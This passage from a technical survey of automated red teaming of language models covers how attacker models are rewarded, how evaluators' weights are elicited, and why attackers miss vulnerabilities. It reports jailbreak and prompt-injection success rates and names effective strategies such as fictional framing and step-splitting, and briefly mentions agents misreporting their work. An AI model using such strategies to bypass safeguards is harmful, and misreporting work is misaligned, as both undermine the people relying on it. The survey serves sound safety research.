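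The total reward cancels out, and the optimum is the same. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. To discourage gibberish, they replace the reference probability with a threshold. An attack gets no reward if its least likely words are too unlikely, and otherwise keeps its full harm score.

They took 1,024 attacks from each method and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. The attacker and target each had 1.5 billion parameters, and the figures are averages of three trials.

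| Method | Success rate | Distinct groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The new loss is only part of the reason for the last result. With the old loss, replacing the reference probability with the pass mark raised the number of groups from 14 to 67. Switching to the new loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. So the way realism entered the reward made at least as much difference as the training objective. The groups come from an ordinary sentence embedding, which is much more sensitive to subject than to strategy, so the 134 groups could contain far fewer distinct strategies.

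### Training attackers to fill a grid

In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), Wang and colleagues combine a GFlowNet with an archive. Their grid of 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles has 154 cells. At each training step, the program picks a cell and tells the attacker which category $c$ and style $s$ to use. The reward is

$$R(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; h(x,y)\,\big]$$

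where the two probabilities are the judges' confidence that the attack belongs in that cell, and $h$ is the harm score of the response $y$. An attack that scores 0.9 for harm in a different category from the requested one earns almost nothing. C can therefore earn a reward whenever the program asks for its cell, and A gets little credit there.

Four attackers, all built on the small model GPT-2, divide the styles among them. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles by giving each attacker in turn the unclaimed style that it writes in most often. Past attacks go into a store divided into the same 154 cells, so a common kind of attack can't push out a rare one.

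Each entry in the next table gives the QD-score and then coverage. The QD-score adds up the highest harm score in each cell, so it can't exceed 154. Coverage here, as is usual for archives, means the share of cells that contain any attack, even an unsuccessful one, so it can be higher than the share of cells in which the attacker succeeds. Ruby Teaming is a version of Rainbow Teaming with a memory of past attacks.

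| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| Imitation of examples labelled by cell | 64.0, 75% | 66.3, 83% | 101.1, 82% |
| GFlowNet | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

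Averaged over the three targets, QDRT's QD-score was 26% higher than the GFlowNet's and its coverage was 28% higher, both in relative terms. On Llama, coverage rose by 22 percentage points. Nearly all of the QD-score gain came from filling more cells. The average harm score of a filled cell barely changed on Llama (from 0.70 with the GFlowNet to 0.69 with QDRT), fell on Gemma from 0.67 to 0.62, and rose on Qwen from 0.82 to 0.86.

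The comparison also favours QDRT because QDRT trains on the same cells that the test counts, while the ordinary GFlowNet trains without them. A model trained only to imitate examples labelled by cell, without reinforcement learning, had slightly higher coverage than the GFlowNet on all three targets. Giving the attacker a specific cell to aim for may therefore account for much of the gain in coverage.

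Wang and colleagues tested the components on three smaller targets. Using several attackers worked better than using a single GFlowNet. Adding the divided store, then requests for particular cells, and then the reassignment of styles improved results each time. The exact number of attackers seems less important. On Gemma 2 9B, going from two to eight raised the QD-score from 91.3 to 99.6 and coverage from 96% to 98%. When another model relabelled the attack styles, QDRT still scored 25% to 34% higher than the GFlowNet, so its advantage doesn't depend on how one model labels styles.

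### Making found attacks stop paying

A developer can also change the target during the search. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to refuse the attacks in 12 of their archives. Attacks from three other archives then succeeded 0.3% of the time, down from 92%. But a new search against the fine-tuned model found other successful attacks, which filled 39% of its archive.

Yun and colleagues train a GFlowNet attacker for a while, fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far, and then restart the attacker from its original model against the updated target. The restart matters because the old attacker has specialised in attacks that no longer work. After several rounds, they train a final attacker to imitate successful attacks from every round. The variety of attacks levelled off after about five rounds.

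Active Attacks compared its method with an ordinary GFlowNet by hardening one copy of a target against each attacker's output, then attacking each copy with the other attacker. Active Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the copy hardened with the GFlowNet's attacks, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy hardened with Active Attacks' output. Many of the GFlowNet's attacks belonged to the same few categories of harm, even though they had looked varied by embedding distance. The extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time.

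Whether this would uncover C depends on the reward. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the harm scores of A and B to zero and leaves C's unchanged. With equal weights, A's reward falls to 0.05, but B still gets 0.475 for its realism and beats C, even though B is now harmless. C wins only if the weight on harm is above about 0.53. If the reward were instead the product of harm and realism, A and B would both get zero and C would win.

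Fine-tuning against A could also fix C. The attacker would then never find C, even though the original target, which may already be in use, would still have that weakness. An attack found in a late round has only been shown to work on a modified copy, so an evaluator should also test it on the original.

### One attacker for many weights

A developer who is unsure which reward weights to use could train a single attacker on many different weights. At each step, the training program draws weights at random, includes them in the attacker's input and uses them to compute the reward. After training, the developer can request attacks for any weights without training again. *Multi-Objective GFlowNets* (2022) trains GFlowNets this way. *Sample-efficient Multi-objective Molecular Optimization with GFlowNets* (2023) does so because training a separate model for every set of weights becomes impractical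 as the number of objectives grows.

This can find attacks that a coarse sweep misses. The improved C, at (0.60, 0.60), lost in all six runs of the earlier sweep, but it wins at about 18% of weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A developer who drew mostly extreme weights could still miss it. *Multi-Objective GFlowNets* confirms that the distribution of weights affects which parts of the front the model captures.

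The original C is an unsupported point, so it won't score highest however many weights are drawn. *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) makes the same criticism of weighted sums in this setting. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best one for every choice of weights. For A, B and the original C, a policy that always writes A and another that always writes B form such a set, even though neither ever writes C.

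A GFlowNet writes C, but varying the weights doesn't make it write C more often. If the attacker samples in proportion to the plain reward, C makes up 30% of its attacks at every weight. If the developer raises the reward to the tenth power, C makes up 9.7% at equal weights but 0.4% when the weight on harm is 0.2 or 0.8, so an attacker trained on randomly drawn weights would write C less often than one trained with equal weights throughout.

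To make C win, the developer has to change what the random numbers control. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that these numbers can be the parameters of a nonlinear rule. Under the Chebyshev rule, for example, C wins for about a quarter of evenly drawn weights. *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2023) replaces the weights with a region of the score space. An attacker asked for harm and realism scores near 0.45 would earn its reward by writing C, however high the sums for A and B are. This is like an archive whose cells are ranges of scores, so it needs no list of attack styles. But some requested regions may contain no attacks, and searching those wastes time.

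### Fixed lists and growing grids

A grid's categories determine in advance what counts as new. Samvelyan and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that they chose the categories beforehand and the search can't add any. In QDRT, the judge must give every attack one of 11 style labels. If an attack uses a trick that isn't on the list, and the judge spreads its confidence evenly over all 11 labels, the attack earns at most an eleventh of its harm score in any cell. The reward then discourages the kind of discovery that an evaluator might value most. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of using other lists to future work.

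Some evidence suggests that these limits matter in practice. When Kwon and colleagues hardened a target with Rainbow Teaming's attacks, their own attacker still succeeded 83% of the time. When they hardened it with their own attacks, Rainbow Teaming succeeded 0.2% of the time. They attribute the difference to Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid, but Rainbow Teaming also had a lower success rate to begin with, so its attacks may have been weaker training material.

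Different cells can contain similar attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on similarity to the parent, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused the same effective attacks in many cells. Word overlap within the archive, measured by self-BLEU, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, so counting only successful cells would make the less varied archive look better.

A finer grid makes it less likely that C shares a cell with A, but searching it takes more attempts. If an attacker succeeds in 1% of its attempts in a given cell, it needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At that rate, 154 cells take about 46,000 attempts, and testing every cell in eight languages takes about 368,000. Rewriting attacks from neighbouring cells can reduce the number of attempts, though probably by less for a cell that needs an entirely different approach.

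So many attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. At the 1.4% false-alarm rate that *Escaping Alignment* found on hard prompts, 299 failed attempts would produce at least one false success in about 98% of cells, and an archive that keeps the highest score would tend to preserve it. Comparing responses in pairs, as Samvelyan and colleagues do, should help, but human checks are still needed. In their cybersecurity archives, an automated judge counted every attack as successful, while a human expert accepted 80% to 94%, depending on the target.

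## How evaluators' priorities are elicited

Someone has to decide how much each score counts, whatever rule combines them. Developers mostly pick numbers that look reasonable and adjust them when the attacks look wrong. Decision analysis, which studies how people choose between options with several qualities, has more careful ways of asking people how much each quality matters to them.

In a weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate. With weight $w$ on harm and $1-w$ on realism, an attack can gain $\Delta h$ in harm and lose $\Delta r$ in realism without changing its reward if

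$$w\,\Delta h = (1-w)\,\Delta r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta h} = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

With $w = 0.8$, a gain of 0.1 in harm makes up for a loss of 0.4 in realism. An evaluator who would give up at most 0.1 of realism for that gain should have $w = 0.5$. So a developer can ask for the most realism the evaluator would give up to raise harm from 0.5 to 0.6, and calculate the weight from the answer. If a weighted sum describes the evaluator's priorities, the answer will be the same for a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

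### Importance without a range

Asking evaluators how important harm is compared with realism is simpler, but the answer doesn't determine the reward, because a weight's effect also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose an evaluator says that harm is twice as important, and the developer sets the weights to 2 and 1. If harm scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 but realism scores run only from 0.74 to 0.87, attacks can differ by up to 1.6 points on weighted harm and 0.13 on weighted realism, so harm counts about twelve times as much. If the developer first rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, the same weights make harm count twice as much.

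The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* warns against basing weights on importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in the choice.

The wording of the question also affects people's answers. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes interviews with 25 Russian healthcare decision makers. They ranked the criteria differently when they rated each one's importance separately than when they compared improvements over stated ranges.

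### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the question includes the range of each score, because the developer first states its worst and best levels among the attacks under consideration. The evaluator then imagines an attack at the worst level on every score and chooses which score to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the evaluator rates the other swings against it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50.

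To turn the points $W_k$ into weights on the raw scores, divide by the size of the range:

$$w_k \propto \frac{W_k}{\text{best}_k - \text{worst}_k}$$

In the example above, 100 points for harm and 50 for realism give $100/0.8 = 125$ and $50/0.13 \approx 385$. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.25 on harm and 0.75 on realism. Realism gets the larger weight, even though the evaluator values the harm swing twice as much, because the realism score can rise by only 0.13, compared with 0.8 for harm.

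This conversion assumes that the reward uses raw scores. If training divides each score by its standard deviation, as in CoFiBreak, the developer must multiply each weight by that standard deviation to preserve the evaluator's exchange rate. The standard deviation changes from batch to batch, so no fixed weight preserves the rate exactly.

Small errors in the points can matter. In an illustration from the government guide, four criteria have weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. Changing the weights to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10% puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5. (The guide gives one of the runner-up's scores as 40 in one table and 80 in the next. With 40, the original leader wins under both sets of weights.)

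People also tend to spread their points too evenly, and they adjust too little when a range changes.

### Choices and fitted weights

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between complete options and infers the weights from their choices. For two attacks $x$ and $y$, a simple version of the model is

$$P(x \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\beta_h (h_x - h_y) + \beta_r (r_x - r_y)]}}$$

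The input is a list of choices, and the output is the pair of coefficients that makes those choices most likely. Their ratio is the exchange rate between harm and realism, and larger coefficients mean the person chooses more consistently. With $\beta_h = 6$ and $\beta_r = 3$, an attack that is 0.2 more harmful than an equally realistic alternative is chosen about 77% of the time, and a gain of 0.2 in harm offsets a loss of 0.4 in realism. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses this kind of experiment to measure how people trade off ethical principles for AI systems.

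Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, used both methods to measure how 459 Dutch adults with diabetes valued seven attributes of glucose monitors, including cost, precision and the risk of skin irritation. Cost and precision ranked highest under both methods. But the most important attribute was 14.9 times as important as the least important one in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times as important in swing weighting. Participants also found the choice experiment easier to understand and answer.

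If a developer got ratios like these for harm and realism, the weight on harm would be 0.94 by one method and 0.58 by the other. Among the three attack families from earlier, with the improved C at (0.60, 0.60), the severe attack A scores highest at 0.94 and C narrowly scores highest at 0.58. Whichello and colleagues consider the choice experiment more informative because it separates the attributes more clearly. Clearer separation doesn't prove that its weights are more accurate, since a method can exaggerate differences.

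Choice models have weaknesses too. The formula above produces a weight even for someone whose priorities don't fit the weighted sum it assumes. Standard models also assume that adding an option to a list does not change the relative popularity of the others, which *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) traces to Luce's choice axiom. Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to pick A or C, and the developer adds a reworded copy of A to the list. The model predicts that each option will get a third of the choices, but the two versions of A would probably split A's half.

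Near-copies are a particular problem in red teaming because how much an attack adds to diversity depends on the other attacks in the collection. To learn how much an evaluator values diversity, a developer should ask the evaluator to choose between collections of attacks, for example ten versions of one severe attack and ten different milder ones.

### Rankings and adaptive questions

Ranking is quicker than assigning points. If an evaluator picks the best and worst of four attacks, those two answers settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons, as *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) points out.

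Ranking the scores themselves gives much less information. If an evaluator only says that the swing in harm matters more than the swing in realism, any weight on harm between 0.5 and 1 is possible. The rank-order centroid method averages all the weights that fit the ranking, which gives harm a weight of 0.75 here. For seven attributes, it always gives the top one about 18 times the weight of the bottom one, however much the evaluator thinks they differ in importance, so most of the weights' apparent precision comes from the formula.

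A developer can ask fewer questions by basing each one on the previous answers. Suppose attack A is more harmful than attack B by $\Delta h$, and B is more realistic by $\Delta r$. A weighted sum with weight $w$ on harm and $1 - w$ on realism ranks them equally at $w = \Delta r/(\Delta h + \Delta r)$. If the two differences are equal, the evaluator's choice shows whether $w$ is above or below 0.5. If the evaluator picks A, the next pair could offer 0.2 more harm for 0.6 less realism, which tests whether $w$ is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five answers narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

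The drawback is that one wrong early answer sends all the later questions to the wrong part of the range, and none of them retests that answer. Repeating a few questions in a different order would help.

Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, used an adaptive method to have 12 security experts rank 66 types of software vulnerability by severity. Their program inserts each new type into an already sorted list, so it recorded an average of only 216 relationships per expert, out of 2,145 possible pairs. The ranking still took an average of 3.5 hours.

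One expert did the whole exercise backwards, rating the most severe vulnerabilities as the least severe. The team noticed because the answers disagreed with the other experts' on 82% of pairs. Another expert, who had finished in 43 minutes, repeated the exercise and disagreed with their earlier answers on 27.9% of pairs. Two different experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs on average, counting cases where only one of them called the pair equal, and chose opposite directions on 14.4%.

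### Testing whether a weighted sum fits

Two questions can show that no weighted sum describes an evaluator's priorities. The developer describes A, with scores of (0.95, 0.10) for harm and realism, B, with (0.10, 0.95), and the original C, with (0.45, 0.45), and asks the evaluator to compare C with each of the others. Suppose the evaluator prefers C both times. Under a weighted sum, preferring C to A requires

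$$0.45 > 0.10 + 0.85w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w < 0.41$$

and preferring C to B requires

$$0.45 > 0.95 - 0.85w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 0.59$$

No weight satisfies both conditions. The developer learns this before training anything, whereas a sweep of training runs might show only that the attacker keeps finding A and B.

The test works only when C lies below the straight line between A and B. With the improved C at (0.60, 0.60), the same two answers are consistent with a weighted sum for any $w$ between 0.41 and 0.59.

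A careless answer can cause a false alarm. Suppose the evaluator does follow a weighted sum but answers one question in ten wrongly. If $w$ is between 0.41 and 0.59, choosing C both times takes two mistakes, which happens 1% of the time. Outside that range, it takes only one, which happens 9% of the time. If the developer uses three different sets of attacks and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm on all three is at most 0.07%.

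Further questions can suggest which rule to use instead. The next table shows which attack wins at equal weights when the developer offers a choice between A and a balanced attack that scores the same on both measures. Because A and B mirror each other, the pattern is the same with B in place of A.

| Score of the balanced attack on both measures | Sum | Product | Harmonic mean | Chebyshev rule |
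|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | A | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| 0.25 | A | A | Balanced | Balanced |
| 0.15 | A | A | A | Balanced |

If an evaluator prefers the balanced attack, C, when its scores are 0.45 but prefers A when C's scores are 0.25, a product of the scores fits those choices better than a Chebyshev rule. Alternatively, a sum may be the right formula with the scores on the wrong scale, since taking the square root of both scores also makes C win at equal weights. These answers alone can't separate the two explanations, but either way the developer should change the reward formula, because no choice of weights in the current one will match the evaluator's preferences.

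The developer should also ask whether the evaluator would rather receive a hundred attacks like C, or fifty like A and fifty like B. An evaluator who prefers C to either A or B alone may still want the mixture because it exposes two weaknesses. That evaluator partly values diversity, so a rule that trains the attacker to write only C would serve them badly.

Evaluators' answers test the combination rule if they see only the scores. If they read the transcripts, a preference for C could simply mean that the judge scored its harm too low.

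### Judgements about AI harms

When an attacker looks for several kinds of harm, its harm score also depends on how much weight a leaked address gets relative to bad medical advice or help with a weapon. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' reasoning.

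The experts rated severity from 1 to 5 for the risks they knew well, assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures against them. The five highest averages were between 3.44 and 3.49, so they barely distinguish those risks. But the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 12.8% for false or misleading information, which had almost the same average severity. An evaluator who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes would rank the two differently from one who cares about average harm.

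The kind of question affected the ranking here too. When Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to name three top concerns, overreliance on AI ranked 8th of the 24 risks, though it ranked 20th by severity. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by only 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if experts had chosen three at random.

Members of the public also disagree about how harmful prompts are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm. They gave higher ratings to prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, and tended to give lower ratings to those involving psychological and social harm. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated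 people gave lower ones. The participants rated requests rather than a model's responses, but the results suggest that evaluators will disagree most about attacks like C.

Agreement was even lower in *Farsight* (2024), where seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Their average weighted kappa was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weights based on one such rater's answers would mostly reflect that person's opinion.

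Concrete reference points might help evaluators rate severity. *Particip-AI* (2024) anchors its harm scale to jaywalking, theft, arson and terrorism. These examples set the order of the levels but not the distances between them, and a weighted sum needs both. If the levels are scored from 1 to 4, the step from jaywalking to theft counts as much as the step from arson to terrorism. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that raters may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but disagree about how much worse, so it recommends using only the order. Developers can do that when they rank attacks, but to add a severity score to a realism score, they have to decide how far apart the levels are.

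None of these studies trained an attacker. The developers of the main published attackers set the weights and thresholds themselves, sometimes after trying several values. Apparently nobody has yet fitted a red-team attacker's weights to evaluators' choices.

### The example of CVSS

Software security has gone further in turning expert comparisons into scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, based on properties such as whether an attacker needs physical access. For version 3, experts sorted a sample of real flaws into severity levels, and mathematicians looked for an equation that reproduced them. The equation was hard to interpret, and critics questioned its design. But Mell and colleagues found that its scores differed by only 0.13 points on average from the nearest set of scores consistent with the combined rankings of their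 12 experts.

Version 4 starts from comparisons instead, as FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains. The maintainers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of properties, far too many to compare, into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared the groups in pairs. The Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players by their results, then converted the comparisons into points, counting the group judged more severe as the winner. In the usual chess formula, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

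Five of the maintaining committee's more than 30 members marked where they thought low severity should end and medium begin, and did the same for the higher levels. The committee averaged their answers. Within each level, a clustering program gave groups with similar Elo points the same score, and small adjustments then separated the combinations within a group.

A lookup table can record evaluators' priorities by ranking combinations of scores. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, uses a table with six inputs. Such a table can rank a balanced combination above two extreme ones, which a weighted sum sometimes can't. A red team could make a smaller table with three levels each of harm, diversity and realism. An evaluator could sort the 27 combinations with about 100 comparisons, or fewer by skipping pairs where one combination is better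 on every score.

The table would still need small adjustments within each level, as in CVSS, or the attacker would get no reward for partial progress. It would also inherit any bias in the group that filled it in. FIRST warns that the basic CVSS score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk, which depends on who is attacking and what the system is used for. Similarly, the severity of a target's response doesn't show how often anyone would trigger it.

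### Purposes and disagreements

Evaluators sometimes disagree about weights because they have different purposes for the red team in mind. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritising coverage when looking for new risks, fidelity when estimating failure rates, and diversity when collecting examples for safety training. The same person could sensibly give different weights for each task, so a developer should state the purpose before asking evaluators for their priorities.

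To estimate failure rates, an evaluator needs a sample of real requests, or at least an estimate of how often people send each kind. Choosing better weights isn't enough, because training makes successful attacks more common. If an attacker writes realistic prompts and succeeds half the time, that doesn't show that half of similar requests from real users cause harm.

When evaluators with the same purpose disagree, averaging their weights can satisfy none of them. Suppose one evaluator's weight on harm is 0.2 and another's is 0.8, so the first wants B and the second wants A. At the average of 0.5, A and B tie, and training could produce an attacker that writes only A or only B. Instead of averaging, a red team can train an attacker for each evaluator and combine the lists of weaknesses they find. This costs more, or leaves each attacker with a smaller budget.

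Combining evaluators' answers makes more sense when they differ by mistake than when they have different priorities. Mell and colleagues found that their measurements improved as they added experts, with the gains levelling off by about 12 experts. Their voting method still discarded 6.1% of the group's pairwise judgements because they contradicted stronger ones. To tell whether a difference is a mistake, a developer can ask the same person again later, since a considered view should mostly stay the same and random mistakes should change.

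### Choosing before or after training

All these methods can supply weights before training. Hayes and colleagues criticise setting weights this early because whoever sets them is guessing at their effects. For example, doubling the weight on one objective may not double the result. They also object that engineers end up making value judgements that the people responsible for the decision should make.

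The alternative is to train several attackers and let evaluators choose among them. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to choose between actual options than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. The developer can also switch to another trained attacker when priorities change, for example if an incident makes privacy leaks more urgent.

One attacker that Hu and colleagues trained for variety found nearly twice as many topics as their basic version but had a success rate 3.7 percentage points lower. An evaluator who picks it over the basic version considers the extra topics worth at least that loss of success, a trade-off that would be hard to state in advance.

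Evaluators can only choose from the attackers the developer has trained, though. If these were all trained on different weighted sums, perhaps none of them will write C, even if an evaluator would have preferred it. The two-question test is therefore still useful beforehand, because the developer can use it to decide whether to include attackers trained with another rule.

Chance differences between training runs also affect which attacker evaluators choose. With only one run per setting of the reward weights, they may prefer an attacker that happened to train well, and the same weights may not work as well in another run. This matters if they want to reuse the weights against a new target, but hardly matters if they want to use that particular attacker. If the aim is discovery, they can keep the successful attacks from every run, so their choice mainly determines which attacker gets more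 of the remaining budget.

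## Which vulnerabilities are missed, and how to tell

In several comparisons, trained attackers missed whole subjects or methods of attack. An evaluator can recognise a miss only if something else, usually a different attacker, finds the weakness, so the evidence leaves out misses that nobody has noticed. The causes are less certain because the attackers compared tend to differ in several ways at once.

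### Missed topics

Ding and colleagues also ran RFT, an attacker with a reward for harm, a small KL penalty and no diversity term. Against GPT-4o, RFT wrote mostly about hackers, just as CALM wrote mostly about assassins. RedTopic succeeded with many other subjects against the same model, so GPT-4o's robustness doesn't explain why the older attackers didn't.

RedTopic's 21% advantage in entropy over the other trained attackers was measured across 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, defamation, privacy and specialised advice. To give a sense of scale, if another attacker's successes were spread evenly over six categories, 21% more entropy would be equivalent to an even spread over almost nine. One collection of human-written attacks was spread more evenly still, but very few of its attacks worked. (An even spread isn't necessarily the right answer, since a target may really be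 weaker in some categories.)

The weighted sum is unlikely to be the cause here. RFT's reward had no diversity score to weigh against harm. CALM's novelty rewards didn't measure topics, and adding a topic score more than tripled its topic diversity even though it still summed its rewards. RedTopic also had an advantage in exploration because each of its attacks started from a different Reddit post.

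Some kinds of harm can remain rare in a dataset even after red teaming broadens it. *StepSafe* (2026) added 512 red-teamed examples to its data on unsafe agent behaviour. The share of examples in which an agent misreported its work grew 7.9-fold, but environmental harm remained almost absent. It is unclear whether the agents were safe in that respect or the red team rarely tested for it.

### Missed strategies

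The evidence on strategies comes mainly from PIPETTE, He and colleagues' study of hidden instructions. In the comparison described at the start, PISmith hijacked about twice as many of the 560 training tasks as RL-Hammer, but its attacks were worse training material. He and colleagues ran four such comparisons, covering two models and two ways of hardening them, and also included PIPETTE's own attacker. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks.

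| Hardened model | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks were worse training material than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows. But with only 40 test tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the difference was only one or two tasks in every row except the first, where it was eight.

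To check whether the attackers had stopped finding new strategies, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. A program reduced these descriptions to a small dictionary of recurring strategies. Another language model then rated how well the dictionary explained attacks from a method the attackers had not seen, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker keeps finding relevant strategies, its score should keep rising as its dictionary grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two updates. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

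PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that its current dictionary doesn't explain. It still normalises its rewards and combines them in a weighted sum. RL-Hammer's diversity rewards measured wording, and the attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith had a bonus for randomness that shrank once attacks began to succeed. The older attackers therefore most likely missed strategies because their rewards didn't measure strategy, and changing the weights couldn't have fixed that. He et al. don't call low coverage the only cause of the weaker defences. The attackers also collected different numbers of attacks, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human ones.

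CoFiBreak provides similar evidence from conversations. Song and colleagues took the success reward from SEMA, an earlier attacker, and added their diversity rewards. They trained against the same Llama model as SEMA and then replayed the attacks on stronger models. These are the shares of AdvBench behaviours that each attacker elicited at least once in ten attempts:

| Target | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
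|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (training target) | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.9% | 20.0% |

A developer who tested only the training target would have seen almost no difference between the two attackers. SEMA missed most of what CoFiBreak found on Claude Opus 4.6, but did slightly better than CoFiBreak on GPT-5-mini. How much a narrow attacker misses therefore depends on whether its few strategies work on the target.

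The strategies that worked also differed between targets. Fictional framing was the most common in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, while breaking a request into steps was the most common on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses on each model, and many rarer ones made up the rest. Because CoFiBreak never trained against these models and the attacker's weights were the same throughout, the differences must come from the models themselves or from how the judge handled their responses.

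Attackers with no red-teaming reward can also miss strategies. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by language models to break into the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite was the most reliable, fully succeeding in 85% of its runs, but it never tried using stolen passwords on another service. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56% of its runs, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs.

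### Severe flaws and easily exploited ones

Security researchers distinguish how much harm a flaw can cause (its severity) from how easily someone can trigger it (its exploitability). *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that trained attackers concentrate on severe individual flaws, while people working by hand have found more of the easily exploited ones, such as a simple trick that works for many harmful requests. The 2026 conference version of *Auto-RT* adds that this focus limits detection of easily exploited flaws.

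Their own attacker therefore looks for general strategies. One model writes a strategy, and another applies it to a list of harmful requests. The table gives the average success rate of each method's 100 best strategies on requests the method had not trained on.

| Target | Untrained attacker shown four examples | Ordinary reinforcement learning | AUTO-RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29.6% | 32.0% | 56.4% |
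| Vicuna 13B | 20.8% | 17.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.8% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 5.9% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

On three of these four targets, ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than no training. The untrained attacker could already write strategies that worked, so training must have made it use them less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. When a target refuses almost everything, the harm score is nearly always zero, and the attacker learns to satisfy the other reward terms instead.

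AUTO-RT gives partial credit for attacks that work on a deliberately weakened copy of the target. It also stops an attempt early, with a penalty, if the strategy is repetitive or the attack has drifted from the original request. This early stopping is a gate, so the experiment changes both how the reward terms are combined and how the attacker explores, and it can't separate the two effects.

These results don't directly test the argument about severity, because the judge in this experiment returned only a yes or no. Ordinary training may even favour some easily exploited flaws, since attacks that many prompts can trigger start with a higher total probability. But if a reward has no score for how many requests a strategy works on, a general trick gets no more reward per success than one that works only once. An evaluator who cares about exploitability has to add that score before its weight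 can matter.

### Finding the cause of a known miss

When another method finds an attack that the trained attacker missed, a developer can narrow down the cause without training anything:

1. Run the attack on the original target several times, and have a person check the responses. If it fails, there was no miss.
2. Score it with the judge used in training. If a person considers the response harmful and the judge doesn't, the judge is at fault.
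3. Compare its diversity score with that of a reworded old attack. If a new strategy scores no higher, the reward couldn't recognise it as new.
4. Calculate its total reward and compare it with the rewards of the attacks that the attacker preferred.
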